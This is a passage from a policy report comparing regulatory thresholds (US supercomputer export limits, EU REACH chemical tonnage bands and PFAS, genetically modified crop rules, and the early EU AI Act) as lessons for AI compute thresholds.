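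Sony's PlayStation 2 had similar trouble in spring 2000, though under Japanese rules rather than the American speed limit. Japan's trade ministry thought the console's components could be adapted for weapons, and the Los Angeles Times's *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* described how a missile could use a camera and image processing to find its target. Quang Hong (2000) reported on the trade site Game Developer that Japanese law required a licence to export any possible military technology worth more than $472, which in practice meant any shipment of more than one console. The rule therefore covered a consumer product that had already sold 1.4 million units in Japan, and by mid-April the ministry was moving to simplify the procedure.

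### The gap between availability and military need

Officials had tried to base the limit on evidence. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) worked out a method for the government in *Building on the Basics*, which became much of the basis for the tiers that President Clinton announced that October. The study tested three premises behind the controls: that there are important military problems a country cannot solve properly without fast computers, that some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and that fast computers have features that make them possible to control. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) restated these premises in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*.

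A workable limit therefore lies between a floor, the speed below which computers are too common to control, and a ceiling, the speed that important military work needs. In 1996 the bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. The gap between the two was narrow. If speeds double every 18 months, the floor rises from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS in about nine months.

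The floor rose as expected. The civilian limit of August 1999 was already above 10,000, so civilian buyers in China could obtain, without a licence, machines as fast as those the bureau had called strategic three years earlier. The ceiling had no fixed value. In July 1999 the White House reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between speeds that were useful to the military and those that were not. The president's report to Congress that month, which the GAO reviewed in 1999, found significant military uses at every speed, including advanced aircraft design and radar work in the range the administration was about to free from control. The report also explained that studying what militaries ran on their computers could not settle the matter, because users tend to buy the fastest machine they can afford, which may be faster than they need.

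From then on the government justified the limits by availability alone. In October 2000 it also dropped the separate limit for military buyers in Tier 3. That distinction had been based on the belief that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain and assemble than four-processor ones, which the agencies no longer held. Computers slow enough for the exemption were still subject to a use-based rule, which required a licence if the exporter knew the sale was for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work.

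### The 1998 statute

Congress distrusted these relaxations. In November 1997 it passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover foreign availability, all potential military uses at the new speeds, and the effect of those uses on national security.

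The government tied the military limit to the notification level, so changes to either had to wait 180 days. In July 1999 it declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable, but military buyers still needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. With speeds doubling every 18 months, computers become about 26 per cent faster in that time. By January 2001 Congress had cut the wait to 60 days.

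The executive branch, as well as the statute, caused delay. The bureau had designed the 1996 limits to last 18 to 24 months, so a new review was due by January 1998. The government did not announce new limits until July 1999, a year and a half late, and the civilian limit then took effect without a 180-day wait. In 1999 the government promised to review the limits every six months, and after that it raised them much more often.

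Through notification, the government also learned of sales it would not otherwise have known about. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for Tier 3, including 1,924 for China, and only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence. But the GAO's *Export Controls* pointed out that when officials checked a computer after delivery, they confirmed where it was but not what it was being used for.

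It was reasonable to require reports to Congress, but the government never met the requirement properly. The GAO found in 1999 that the president had discussed the importance of the American computer industry instead of the effect on national security, and in 2000 that two further reports had ignored clusters. According to IT World Canada, the increase to 190,000 MTOPS relied on a forecast that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The GAO judged that increase inadequately justified too.

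### A new unit in 2006

By 2000 government computer experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was out of date. They told the GAO that the measure did not account for new processor designs or for clusters. An advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have accounted for clusters.

Other proposals went further than a new unit of measurement. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. In 1998 the GAO recommended that the government consider rating each machine at the highest speed to which a buyer could expand it, or requiring manufacturers to modify machines for Tier 3 so that buyers could not upgrade them. The GAO later reported that the Commerce and Defense Departments had examined neither option. Indexing would have prevented Apple's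 problem, since the limit would have risen with the speed of ordinary chips. But it would also have disconnected the limit from military need, because an index based on the market follows the speed of widely available computers.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, after the countries that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the change. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), in the Federal Register, expresses the new measure in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The formula counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientific simulations often need, so 32-bit arithmetic no longer counted. It also gives vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical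 of specialised supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. These changes made it easier to distinguish a weapons laboratory's machine from a games console. Choosing the threshold was still as hard as before, and the GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president's report did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 statute.

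### Poor proxy or late updating?

One explanation of this history is that speed was a poor proxy for military danger. The GAO testified in 2000 that the executive branch had never clearly explained which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. A June 1998 Energy Department study suggests why that was difficult. It found that a fast computer's value to a nuclear weapons programme depended on how complex the weapon was and whether the country had good test data. A country with records from many nuclear tests could gain much more from a machine with a given MTOPS rating than a country with none.

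The other explanation is that the limits worked for some years and failed only because the government updated them too slowly. There is evidence that they worked for a time. American companies and their partners dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own export controls. The GAO testified in 1998 that Tier 3 countries apparently could not obtain machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. The controls therefore probably kept some fast machines out of some laboratories, or at least delayed them. This does not establish that any weapons programme suffered, and neither the GAO nor the studies by Goodman and colleagues could measure that.

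Updating the licensing threshold more quickly would have removed the pointless paperwork for desktop computers, but it could not have kept computing power from a country willing to build clusters. Each increase also gave up control over speeds with known military uses. The more basic fault was that the rule rated single machines, while buyers could assemble the same computing power from parts too slow to need a licence. Today's compute thresholds avoid this fault because they count all the operations in a training run, however many machines share the work.

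## European chemicals law: duties set by tonnage

The United States had to keep raising its limits on computer exports because computers kept getting faster. The European Union's main chemicals law also sets duties by quantity, but its lowest threshold has stayed at one tonne a year since 2006. A tonne of a given solvent does no more harm now than it did then, so lawmakers have had little reason to change the threshold.

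The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), replaced a system in which a firm's duties depended on how long a chemical had been on the market. By the 1990s a firm had to notify the authorities of a new substance and supply test results once it sold as little as ten kilograms a year. The roughly 100,000 substances already on the European market by September 1981 were exempt from this rule, and they made up over 99 per cent of the volume sold. In 1999 the European Chemicals Bureau, then part of the European Commission, found a full basic set of publicly available safety data for only 14 per cent of the chemicals that firms made or imported in the largest quantities, and no such data for 21 per cent. Manufacturers also had little reason to find out what their customers did with these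 chemicals.

### The tonnage bands

Under REACH, any firm that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains in its summary of the law that chemicals in finished objects also count if the object is meant to release them. A scented eraser is one such object.

Under Article 12 of the European Union regulation and its annexes, a firm must supply more safety data as tonnage increases. Each tonnage band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

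| Tonnes a year, per firm | Main information added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a short-term fish test, a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, a study of development in the womb, long-term tests on aquatic life, build-up in fish |
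| 1,000 or more | A study of fertility and offspring, a second study of development in the womb, long-term effects on soil life |

Suppose a hypothetical company makes a liquid that keeps plastic flexible. If it makes 800 kilograms a year, it does not have to register the liquid. At 2 tonnes a year it files the basic data, and if the liquid was on the market before 1981, it may only need to describe physical properties such as flammability, unless there are signs of a hazard. At 30 tonnes it needs a 28-day study in rats. It also writes a safety report, which must estimate workers' and consumers' exposure if the liquid turns out to be hazardous. At 300 tonnes the company proposes the longer animal studies and needs ECHA's approval before starting them. The law normally requires the full fertility study only above 1,000 tonnes. If the liquid damages fertility, it has that property at 2 tonnes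 too, when the company does not have to test for it.

### Why lawmakers chose tonnage

According to the regulation's preamble, the bands are based on volume because it gives an indication of how much people and the environment could be exposed. Tonnage is also practical, because a firm knows its planned output in advance and an inspector can check the figure against invoices and production records. Nobody has to forecast the size of the whole market, the way American officials had to forecast the speed of next year's chips.

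Cost is another reason to set duties by tonnage. Suppose a study costs €500,000 (an invented figure). A firm that sells one tonne a year would pay €500 per kilogram sold that year, while a firm that sells 1,000 tonnes would pay 50 cents. Requiring every test for every substance would have driven many low-volume chemicals off the market, including harmless ones.

But tonnage is only a rough guide to harm. If one chemical is 10,000 times as toxic per gram as another, and people's exposure per tonne is the same, 900 kilograms of it can do as much damage as 9,000 tonnes of the other. Yet the law requires the fullest set of tests for the 9,000 tonnes and no registration for the 900 kilograms.

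The law also counts each firm's tonnage separately. If 50 importers each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, 45 tonnes enter Europe without any registration, whereas one importer of 45 tonnes would have to supply the 28-day study and a safety report. Above one tonne the problem is smaller, because firms that register the same substance must share their animal data.

Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration at any tonnage. Their makers must instead register the small molecules they build the polymers from, if they use a tonne or more, unless a supplier has already done so. Lawmakers thought most polymers were too large to enter living cells, and there are so many polymers that registering each one would have been a huge task. This reasoning is sensible for a plastic bucket, but it has little bearing on what a polymer releases when a factory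 makes it or an incinerator burns it.

Tonnage bands also set duties for each substance without considering the others. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of chemists to account for mixtures of chemicals that end up in the same river. Four chemicals that each reach 30 per cent of their safe limit can together exceed a safe total.

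### Duties about uses and hazards

REACH sets duties by use as well as by tonnage. A registration must state what the substance is for, and for hazardous substances above 10 tonnes the safety report must set out safe conditions for each use. Suppliers pass these conditions down the supply chain. A business customer who wants to use the chemical in another way can ask the supplier to cover that use. Otherwise, the customer must generally assess the use and report it to ECHA. Lawmakers did not need a list of uses in 2006 because the law obliges firms to report new uses as they arise.

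The way a chemical is used can also reduce the duties. A chemical needs a much shorter file, even in very large amounts, if a factory keeps it sealed in its equipment and turns all of it into something else.

The law's controls on the most hazardous substances apply at any tonnage. The Union can ban or limit a substance under the restriction procedure. It can also place substances on an authorisation list, for instance because they cause cancer or because they persist and build up in the body, and firms then need permission for each use. By July 2026 the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

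One tonne a year therefore triggers paperwork and tests, and the results help decide whether stricter measures follow. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a similar first filter. A crude proxy can work for this purpose if the tests are done and the authorities act on the results.

### PFAS as a test

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) test both conditions. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that they hardly break down in nature, hence the nickname "forever chemicals". They repel water and grease, and manufacturers use them in raincoats, frying pans, firefighting foam and semiconductors. Nobody knows exactly how many exist. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), gives counts from 4,700 in an international database to more than 21,000 on an American government list.

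Yearly tonnage is especially misleading for chemicals that last. Suppose a firm releases 5 tonnes a year of a substance, half of which breaks down each month. The amount in the environment levels off at

5 × (1/12) / ln 2 ≈ 0.6 tonnes.

If the substance never breaks down, the same firm will have left 200 tonnes in the environment after 40 years. *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that ECHA's risk committee similarly concluded that the risk from PFAS grows for as long as use continues, because stocks build up. REACH requires tests of persistence, but its tonnage bands measure only the yearly flow.

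On 18 November 2026, the European Court of Auditors published a critical review, *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026), which found that REACH had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS. The auditors judged that the law's principle of "no data, no market" had largely remained theory for these chemicals. The journalist Klatt reports in *PFAS* (2026) that the lead auditor, Joëlle Elvinger, told the press conference this was partly because the law demands full test data only above 1,000 tonnes a year.

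Elvinger also said that most PFAS are not registered at all, but firms make and use only some 1,400 of the roughly 10,000 that the auditors count. Some PFAS are exempt from registration because they are polymers. Fluoropolymers, such as the coating on non-stick pans, make up 24 to 40 per cent of PFAS on the European market by volume, according to a European Environment Agency figure cited in *Debunking the PFAS competitiveness report* by the campaign group ChemSec.

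Regulators have also been slow to act on the evidence. According to Elvinger, a hazard assessment takes six years on average, and a restriction takes another five. Manufacturers then often replace the restricted PFAS with a closely related chemical that may be just as harmful. Tonnage bands make this substitution easier, because the replacement's tonnage is counted from zero and a firm can begin selling it with little data.

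In 2023 five countries proposed to restrict all PFAS together, with exceptions for particular uses. Restricting them together avoids both the tonnage problem and the substitution problem, but officials have to examine the uses, and they did not know them all. ECHA (2026) lists eight further sectors, including printing, explosives and technical textiles, that the five countries assessed only after businesses and others had commented on the proposal. The agency's committees took these sectors into account but did not evaluate each in detail. The final committee opinion came on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the countries announced their plan, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027. The auditors note that the Union has begun no other new PFAS restrictions since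 the proposal.

PFAS show how a tonnage filter fails when a harmful group consists of many substances, each of which a firm may make in modest amounts. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) cites an estimate that PFAS cost Europe €52 billion to €84 billion a year in healthcare. The tonnage bands cannot be responsible for all of that, since industry began making PFAS in the 1940s, before the bands existed.

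### Registrations, gaps and costs

REACH gave Europe far more information about chemicals in general than it had before. Firms had to register the largest-volume substances and some of the most hazardous ones by 2010. The European Parliament's summary of the law gives 31 May 2018 as the final deadline, which covered everything else above one tonne. By that date, firms had registered about 21,500 substances, compared with the roughly 30,000 the Commission had expected.

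Many of the files were poor. ECHA checks that each new file is complete, but it examines the science in only a sample. The law originally required it to examine at least 5 per cent of the files in each band, and the Commission raised the minimum to 20 per cent in 2020. Most of the files ECHA examined in 2018 lacked important safety information. The agency concentrates on files it has doubts about, so the share among all files is probably lower. Firms had often skipped a test by arguing that their substance resembled one already tested, and this argument was not always sound.

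Some importers do not register at all. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, reports on 2,603 checks in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the registration it needed, and 16 per cent of the restricted substances that inspectors checked broke the rules. The checks were targeted, so the figures may overstate the problem across the whole market, but they show a practical weakness of a yearly total. An inspector can test a drum of paint for a banned ingredient, but needs the importer's books to know whether a year's shipments add up to a tonne.

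In 2003 the Commission forecast that testing and registration would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years. In its 2018 review, the Commission found that registration was costing more than forecast, but still judged that the law's likely benefits to health and the environment were much larger than the costs. Those benefits are hard to measure because most of them are illnesses that people will avoid decades from now.

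### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, to improve the quality of files and speed up restrictions, among other aims. It postponed the proposal several times, and in September 2025 its internal review board rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no revision proposal, because industry needed legal certainty. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that chemical industry associations welcomed this. It also cites a campaign group's count of 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society.

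The Commission can still change the law's annexes without a vote of the full Parliament. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission could use this power to demand more data in the low tonnage bands, though registration of polymers appears to have been dropped. It could therefore fix part of the PFAS problem without changing the one-tonne threshold. As of early December 2026, the main text of REACH remains in force without the promised overhaul.

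### The American alternative

The United States relied more on case-by-case findings of risk. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency usually had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order tests, but it often needed the tests to show that risk. The agency could also order tests if a chemical was produced in large volumes and exposure to it was substantial, but it still had to make the case for each chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

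Congress amended the US Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency can now order many tests without first finding a risk, and it must reach a decision on each new chemical before sale. It still chooses which existing chemicals to evaluate, and evaluates only a few at a time. Comparing the fewer than 200 chemicals for which the agency had required tests with the some 21,500 registered in Europe overstates the European advantage, because many European files rely on old data or on results from similar chemicals instead of new tests. But a European firm must produce a file once the tonnage it makes or imports reaches a set threshold, even if no official suspects its product.

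## Genetically modified crops: rules triggered by technique or by product

European officials can set a chemical firm's duties by the number of tonnes it sells. Tonnage is much less useful for a new crop, because a few sacks of seed can multiply to cover thousands of hectares within a few years. So when biologists learned to move genes between species, governments needed another trigger for regulation. The European Union chose the technique that produced the plant, and Canada chose the traits of the finished plant. The United States said it would judge products, but its agriculture department adopted a rule that depended largely on technique.

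All three governments made these choices before modern gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place and often leaves no foreign DNA in the plant. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) dates CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, to 2012. Gene editing affected each of the three rules differently.

### Three triggers

Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), covers organisms with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. A developer needs a risk assessment and official consent before planting or selling one. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which breeders had used for decades. They expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that change the DNA at random, then grow many plants to find the few with a useful change.

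The Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided American regulation of biotechnology among three agencies under existing laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to regulate products by their characteristics and risks, whatever process had produced them. But the Department of Agriculture's powers came from laws against plant pests. Its 1987 regulations therefore applied to an engineered organism if a plant pest had supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it into the cell.

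At first the rule covered nearly every engineered crop, because genetic engineers usually inserted genes with the help of *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and often switched the genes on with a piece of DNA from a cauliflower virus. The finished crops did not grow tumours or spread the virus. Whether the rule applied therefore depended on how a plant was made, which indicated very little about whether it would harm other plants. Developers needed permission for field trials. To sell the crop freely, they had to show that it was unlikely to be more of a pest than the unmodified plant.

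Since the 1990s, Canada has required authorisation to grow a plant with a novel trait outdoors. A trait is novel if it is new to that species in Canada and could significantly affect the environment. Officials consider, for example, whether the plant could become a weed or pass the trait to wild relatives. The same test applies whether the breeder used radiation or CRISPR.

### What gene editing did to each

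The American trigger began to fail before CRISPR. In 2011 the department told the lawn-care company Scotts that it would not regulate a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had used a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into cells, and none of the DNA came from a plant pest. The department did regulate other crops with the same trait, which contained DNA from plant pests.

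The better-known case was a white button mushroom edited by Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University. He used CRISPR to disable one of the genes for an enzyme that turns the mushrooms brown, removing a few letters of DNA and adding none. In April 2016 the department told Yang that the mushroom contained no DNA from plant pests and needed no permit. The result was sensible, since a mushroom that browns slowly poses little threat to farming. But the department's reason had little to do with what the edit did, so it would have had to give the same answer about many edits with larger effects.

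In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others, that the exemption of mutagenesis from EU GMO rules covered only methods with a long safety record. Plants from newer methods, including gene editing, had to go through the full GMO procedure. The court reasoned that the risks of these methods might resemble those of moving genes between species, and that they could produce altered varieties much faster than radiation or chemicals. A breeder who used CRISPR therefore needed a full risk assessment for the same mutation that another breeder could produce with radiation and sell without GMO authorisation.

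Inspectors could not always tell an edited plant from an unedited one, because no laboratory test can show which of two plants with identical DNA was edited. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the regulation that will replace parts of this regime, cites a 2023 report on this point by the Union's network of GMO laboratories. To enforce the rule, officials would have needed breeders' records, which were hard to get for imported grain.

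Canada needed no new law to regulate gene-edited crops. In 2013 it approved a canola from the company Cibus that tolerated certain herbicides because of a change to a single letter of DNA. Cibus had tried to make the change with a short piece of synthetic DNA, an early form of editing, but later said that the mutation had arisen by chance while the cells were growing in the laboratory. That difference could decide whether GMO law applied in Europe, but it did not matter in Canada because officials were assessing the plant's herbicide tolerance, as they had in the 1990s for canola produced by chemical mutagenesis. Canadian officials later published guidance on how the existing test applies to edited plants.

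Europe and the United States treated gene editing differently largely because of how their rules were drafted. The American regulation listed what it covered, which left out a technique that nobody had thought of, while the European directive included it by covering everything except a list of exemptions. Neither result came from an assessment of what gene editing could do to a plant.

### Does the risk lie in the trait or the technique?

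Supporters of a product trigger argue that a plant harms people or fields because of its traits. In the 1960s American breeders used ordinary crossing to produce Lenape, a potato that made excellent crisps but contained too much of a natural toxin. Growers had already planted it when officials withdrew it in 1970. A rule for engineered crops would not have covered Lenape. Similarly, if farmers rely on one weedkiller year after year, resistant weeds are likely to spread, whether the crop's tolerance came from a bacterial gene or from chemical mutagenesis.

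A technique trigger has a different advantage, in that regulators can apply it before they know which effects to look for. This is the third step of the argument from predictability, applied to plants. In 1990, people knew which plants had received a transferred gene, even though they could not list every way it might affect them. A trait-based rule depends on somebody noticing the trait. The breeders of the Lenape potato raised its toxin level without intending to, and a breeder who describes only the intended changes will leave out accidental ones like this.

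But this argument for caution does not explain where Europe drew the line. Radiation and chemicals usually cause many more unplanned changes than a well-aimed edit does, yet the directive exempted them. The directive's defenders can reply that people had eaten the resulting crops for decades, which is evidence of safety even if nobody had mapped the mutations. That is a good reason to treat a new technique more strictly at first, but also to relax the rules as experience accumulates, and the directive had no simple procedure for doing so.

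In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, favored rules triggered by the product. Their committee recommended safety testing for any new variety, even a conventionally bred one, with novel characteristics that might be hazardous, whether or not they were intended. It examined more than 900 publications, including feeding experiments on animals and chemical comparisons between engineered and ordinary crops. It also compared long-term disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered crops since the 1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern of cancer, obesity, diabetes or other illness that it could attribute to the crops.

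The comparison of disease rates is the weakest of this evidence. Americans and Europeans differ in diet, medicine and much else, so a small or slow effect could go unnoticed, and the committee acknowledged that such effects are hard to detect. Most of the crops in use were also herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. The record therefore shows that the technique had not caused obvious harm in those crops, but not that a new trait is safe, which is a reason to examine traits. For accidental changes, the committee suggested comparing a new variety's DNA and chemistry in detail with those of existing varieties, then testing further if the differences might matter. This deals with much of the Lenape problem, though regulators still have to decide which differences are worrying.

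The Canadian system has drawbacks too. Breeders there have complained that they cannot always predict whether officials will call a trait novel. A breeder knows whether a laboratory used CRISPR, but may not know whether a 15 per cent rise in some nutrient is new enough to count.

### The American revision and its annulment

In May 2020 the Department of Agriculture replaced its plant-pest trigger in the first complete revision of its rules since 1987. The new rule exempted some engineered plants that conventional breeders could also have produced. Officials reviewed whether the others could plausibly pose a pest risk. If they cleared a plant, later plants of the same species with the same trait, working in the same way, needed no review either (Congressional Research Service, *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*). The department reported that reviews under the revised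 process took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California annulled the rule, holding that the department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give adequate reasons for their rules. The court did not find that the exempted plants were dangerous. It also left past decisions in place, since the department had already exempted at least 99 plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

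According to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, published by the department's plant and animal health agency (APHIS), the old regulations came back into force and the department restarted their procedures between January and March 2025. These procedures include the inquiry that developers can use to establish that a plant is not covered. The public interest groups that sued had thus restored case-by-case review for many engineered crops, but also the gap that had left the mushroom unregulated.

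USDA now doubts that it should have separate rules for engineered plants. In May 2026, its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) stated that decades of reviews had found no distinct set of plant-pest risks from genetic engineering. It asked whether the department could use its general plant-pest rules instead. A narrower proposal would exempt, among others, plants that the department has already reviewed and cleared. *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that the department planned to publish this proposal in July 2026 but had not done so by 3 August.

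In November 2026 the department was still using the old petition process. Bergeson & Campbell's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026) describes a petition to exempt from regulation a maize that makes a protein against caterpillars. The department's draft assessment found this maize unlikely to be more of a plant pest than ordinary maize.

### Europe's law of 2026

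The European Union has replaced its single category for edited plants with two. The new regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then, according to the European Commission's page on the law. Europe will have taken ten years from the court ruling to apply a different rule.

A plant belongs to category 1, which the law treats as equivalent to conventional plants, if its changes stay within limits set out in an annex:

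- Each substitution or insertion of new DNA letters is at most 20 letters long. Deletions can be any length.
- No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein has more than three such changes.
- Longer pieces of DNA may come only from plants that breeders could cross with the crop, and generally must not interrupt one of its own genes.
- The plant has at most 20 changes in total for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes. Barley has two copies, so its limit is 40, while bread wheat has six and a limit of 120.

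A category 1 plant needs no GMO risk assessment. The developer submits DNA data, and officials normally have 30 working days to check it against the criteria. Seed bags must carry a label, but food does not have to, and organic farmers cannot use the plants. All other edited plants fall into category 2. They need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states can ban their cultivation. The old law still covers plants with genes from species that breeders could not cross with the crop. It also still covers animals, microorganisms and fungi, so Yang's mushroom would still need full GMO authorisation in Europe.

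The trade publication Just Food was mostly right to describe the reform as a shift from the method to the genetic characteristics of the final plant, though the technique still determines whether a plant comes under the regulation. The limits are on the number of changes to DNA, which is a poor guide to traits. Cibus's canola, with one changed DNA letter, would easily meet them. Lawmakers therefore added a second condition, which keeps herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that produce known insecticides out of category 1. This exclusion applies only to plants made with the new techniques, although the preamble says that badly managed herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

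The table shows how the main rules treat four kinds of plant. The American column covers only the Department of Agriculture's rule.

| Plant | EU until July 2028 | EU afterwards | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant canola from chemical mutagenesis | Exempt from GMO law | Exempt from GMO law | Not covered | Assessment |
| The same mutation made by editing | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Not covered if free of plant-pest DNA | Assessment |
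| Wheat with a few small edits and no novel trait | GMO authorisation | Check of DNA data | Not covered if free of plant-pest DNA | No assessment |
| Maize with an insecticide gene from a bacterium | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Covered if it contains plant-pest DNA | Assessment |

Scientific agencies disagreed about the limits when the Commission proposed them. *French food safety agency ANSES demolishes Commission's assumptions of "equivalence"* (Robinson, 2024), an article for the campaign site GMWatch, reports that the French agency saw no scientific basis for the proposal. EFSA, the Union's food safety authority, answered that plants with these types and numbers of changes already exist through natural or random mutation, and found no additional hazards from the new techniques. Some plant scientists complained that the limits were too strict, since conventional breeding can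 cause larger and more numerous changes. EFSA's finding supports treating plants within the limits like conventional ones, but it does not show that plants with more than 20 edits are dangerous.

The Commission can change the numerical limits without a new law, provided it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer match what nature or conventional breeding can produce. It cannot change the list of two excluded traits, so if another trait causes problems, Parliament and the Council will have to amend the regulation.

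### A technique and a quantity

A breeder can leave the regulated category by switching techniques, even if the plant has the same trait. Compute thresholds are harder to avoid this way, because an AI developer who adopts a new training method still performs arithmetic operations that count towards the total. New methods may weaken the link between compute and capability, but a threshold still applies to any run that exceeds it, whereas the plant-pest rule did not apply to Yang's mushroom at all.

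The comparison with modified crops is closer when a law has to define which operations count toward a compute threshold. If the law counted only pretraining, a developer could move work into reinforcement learning and stay below the threshold with the same total compute, much as Scotts avoided the American rule by using a gene gun and different DNA. A definition that included every operation connected with a model could, like the European rule, cover work that lawmakers had never considered.

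## The EU AI Act: a list of uses, then a compute threshold

The European Union had to write a definition of this kind for its AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence. The law began as a list of uses, and negotiators added a compute threshold only in the final talks, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the largest models must now follow the rules that the threshold triggers, but most of the duties for listed uses will not apply until December 2027 or later.

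### The 2021 list of uses

The law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose. Four practices would be illegal: subliminal manipulation that harms people, harmful exploitation of the weaknesses of children or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. Makers of most other software, such as spam filters, would have no new duties.

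High-risk systems fell between these extremes, and companies could sell them if they met a long set of requirements. Some were safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The rest appeared in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The employment section, for example, included software that screens job applications or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. The maker of such a tool would have to check its training data for bias, document how it worked, keep logs, allow for human oversight and confirm before sale that it met the requirements.

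The Commission expected new uses to appear, so the proposal included a power to extend Annex III by delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed, and the final law has the same limits. The Commission could probably add software that decides which pupils receive extra tutoring, since education is one of the areas. Adding companion chatbots, which belong to none of the areas, would take a new law.

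### Models with no particular purpose

The proposal categorized systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had in mind. The purpose of a program for screening job applications is obvious, but GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling access to, had no single purpose. The proposal contained no rules for such models.

If a small recruitment firm had built a screening tool on GPT-3, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the quality of training data that only OpenAI had seen. OpenAI would have had almost no duties, because it had not made a hiring tool. It was reasonable to hold the firm responsible for how it used the model, but some of the duties required knowledge it did not have. The list also left out harms that no provider intends and that fall outside the eight areas, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

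Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested leaving general-purpose systems outside the law until somebody gave them a regulated use. Diplomats settled on a different approach in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release. It extended the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt, to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions.

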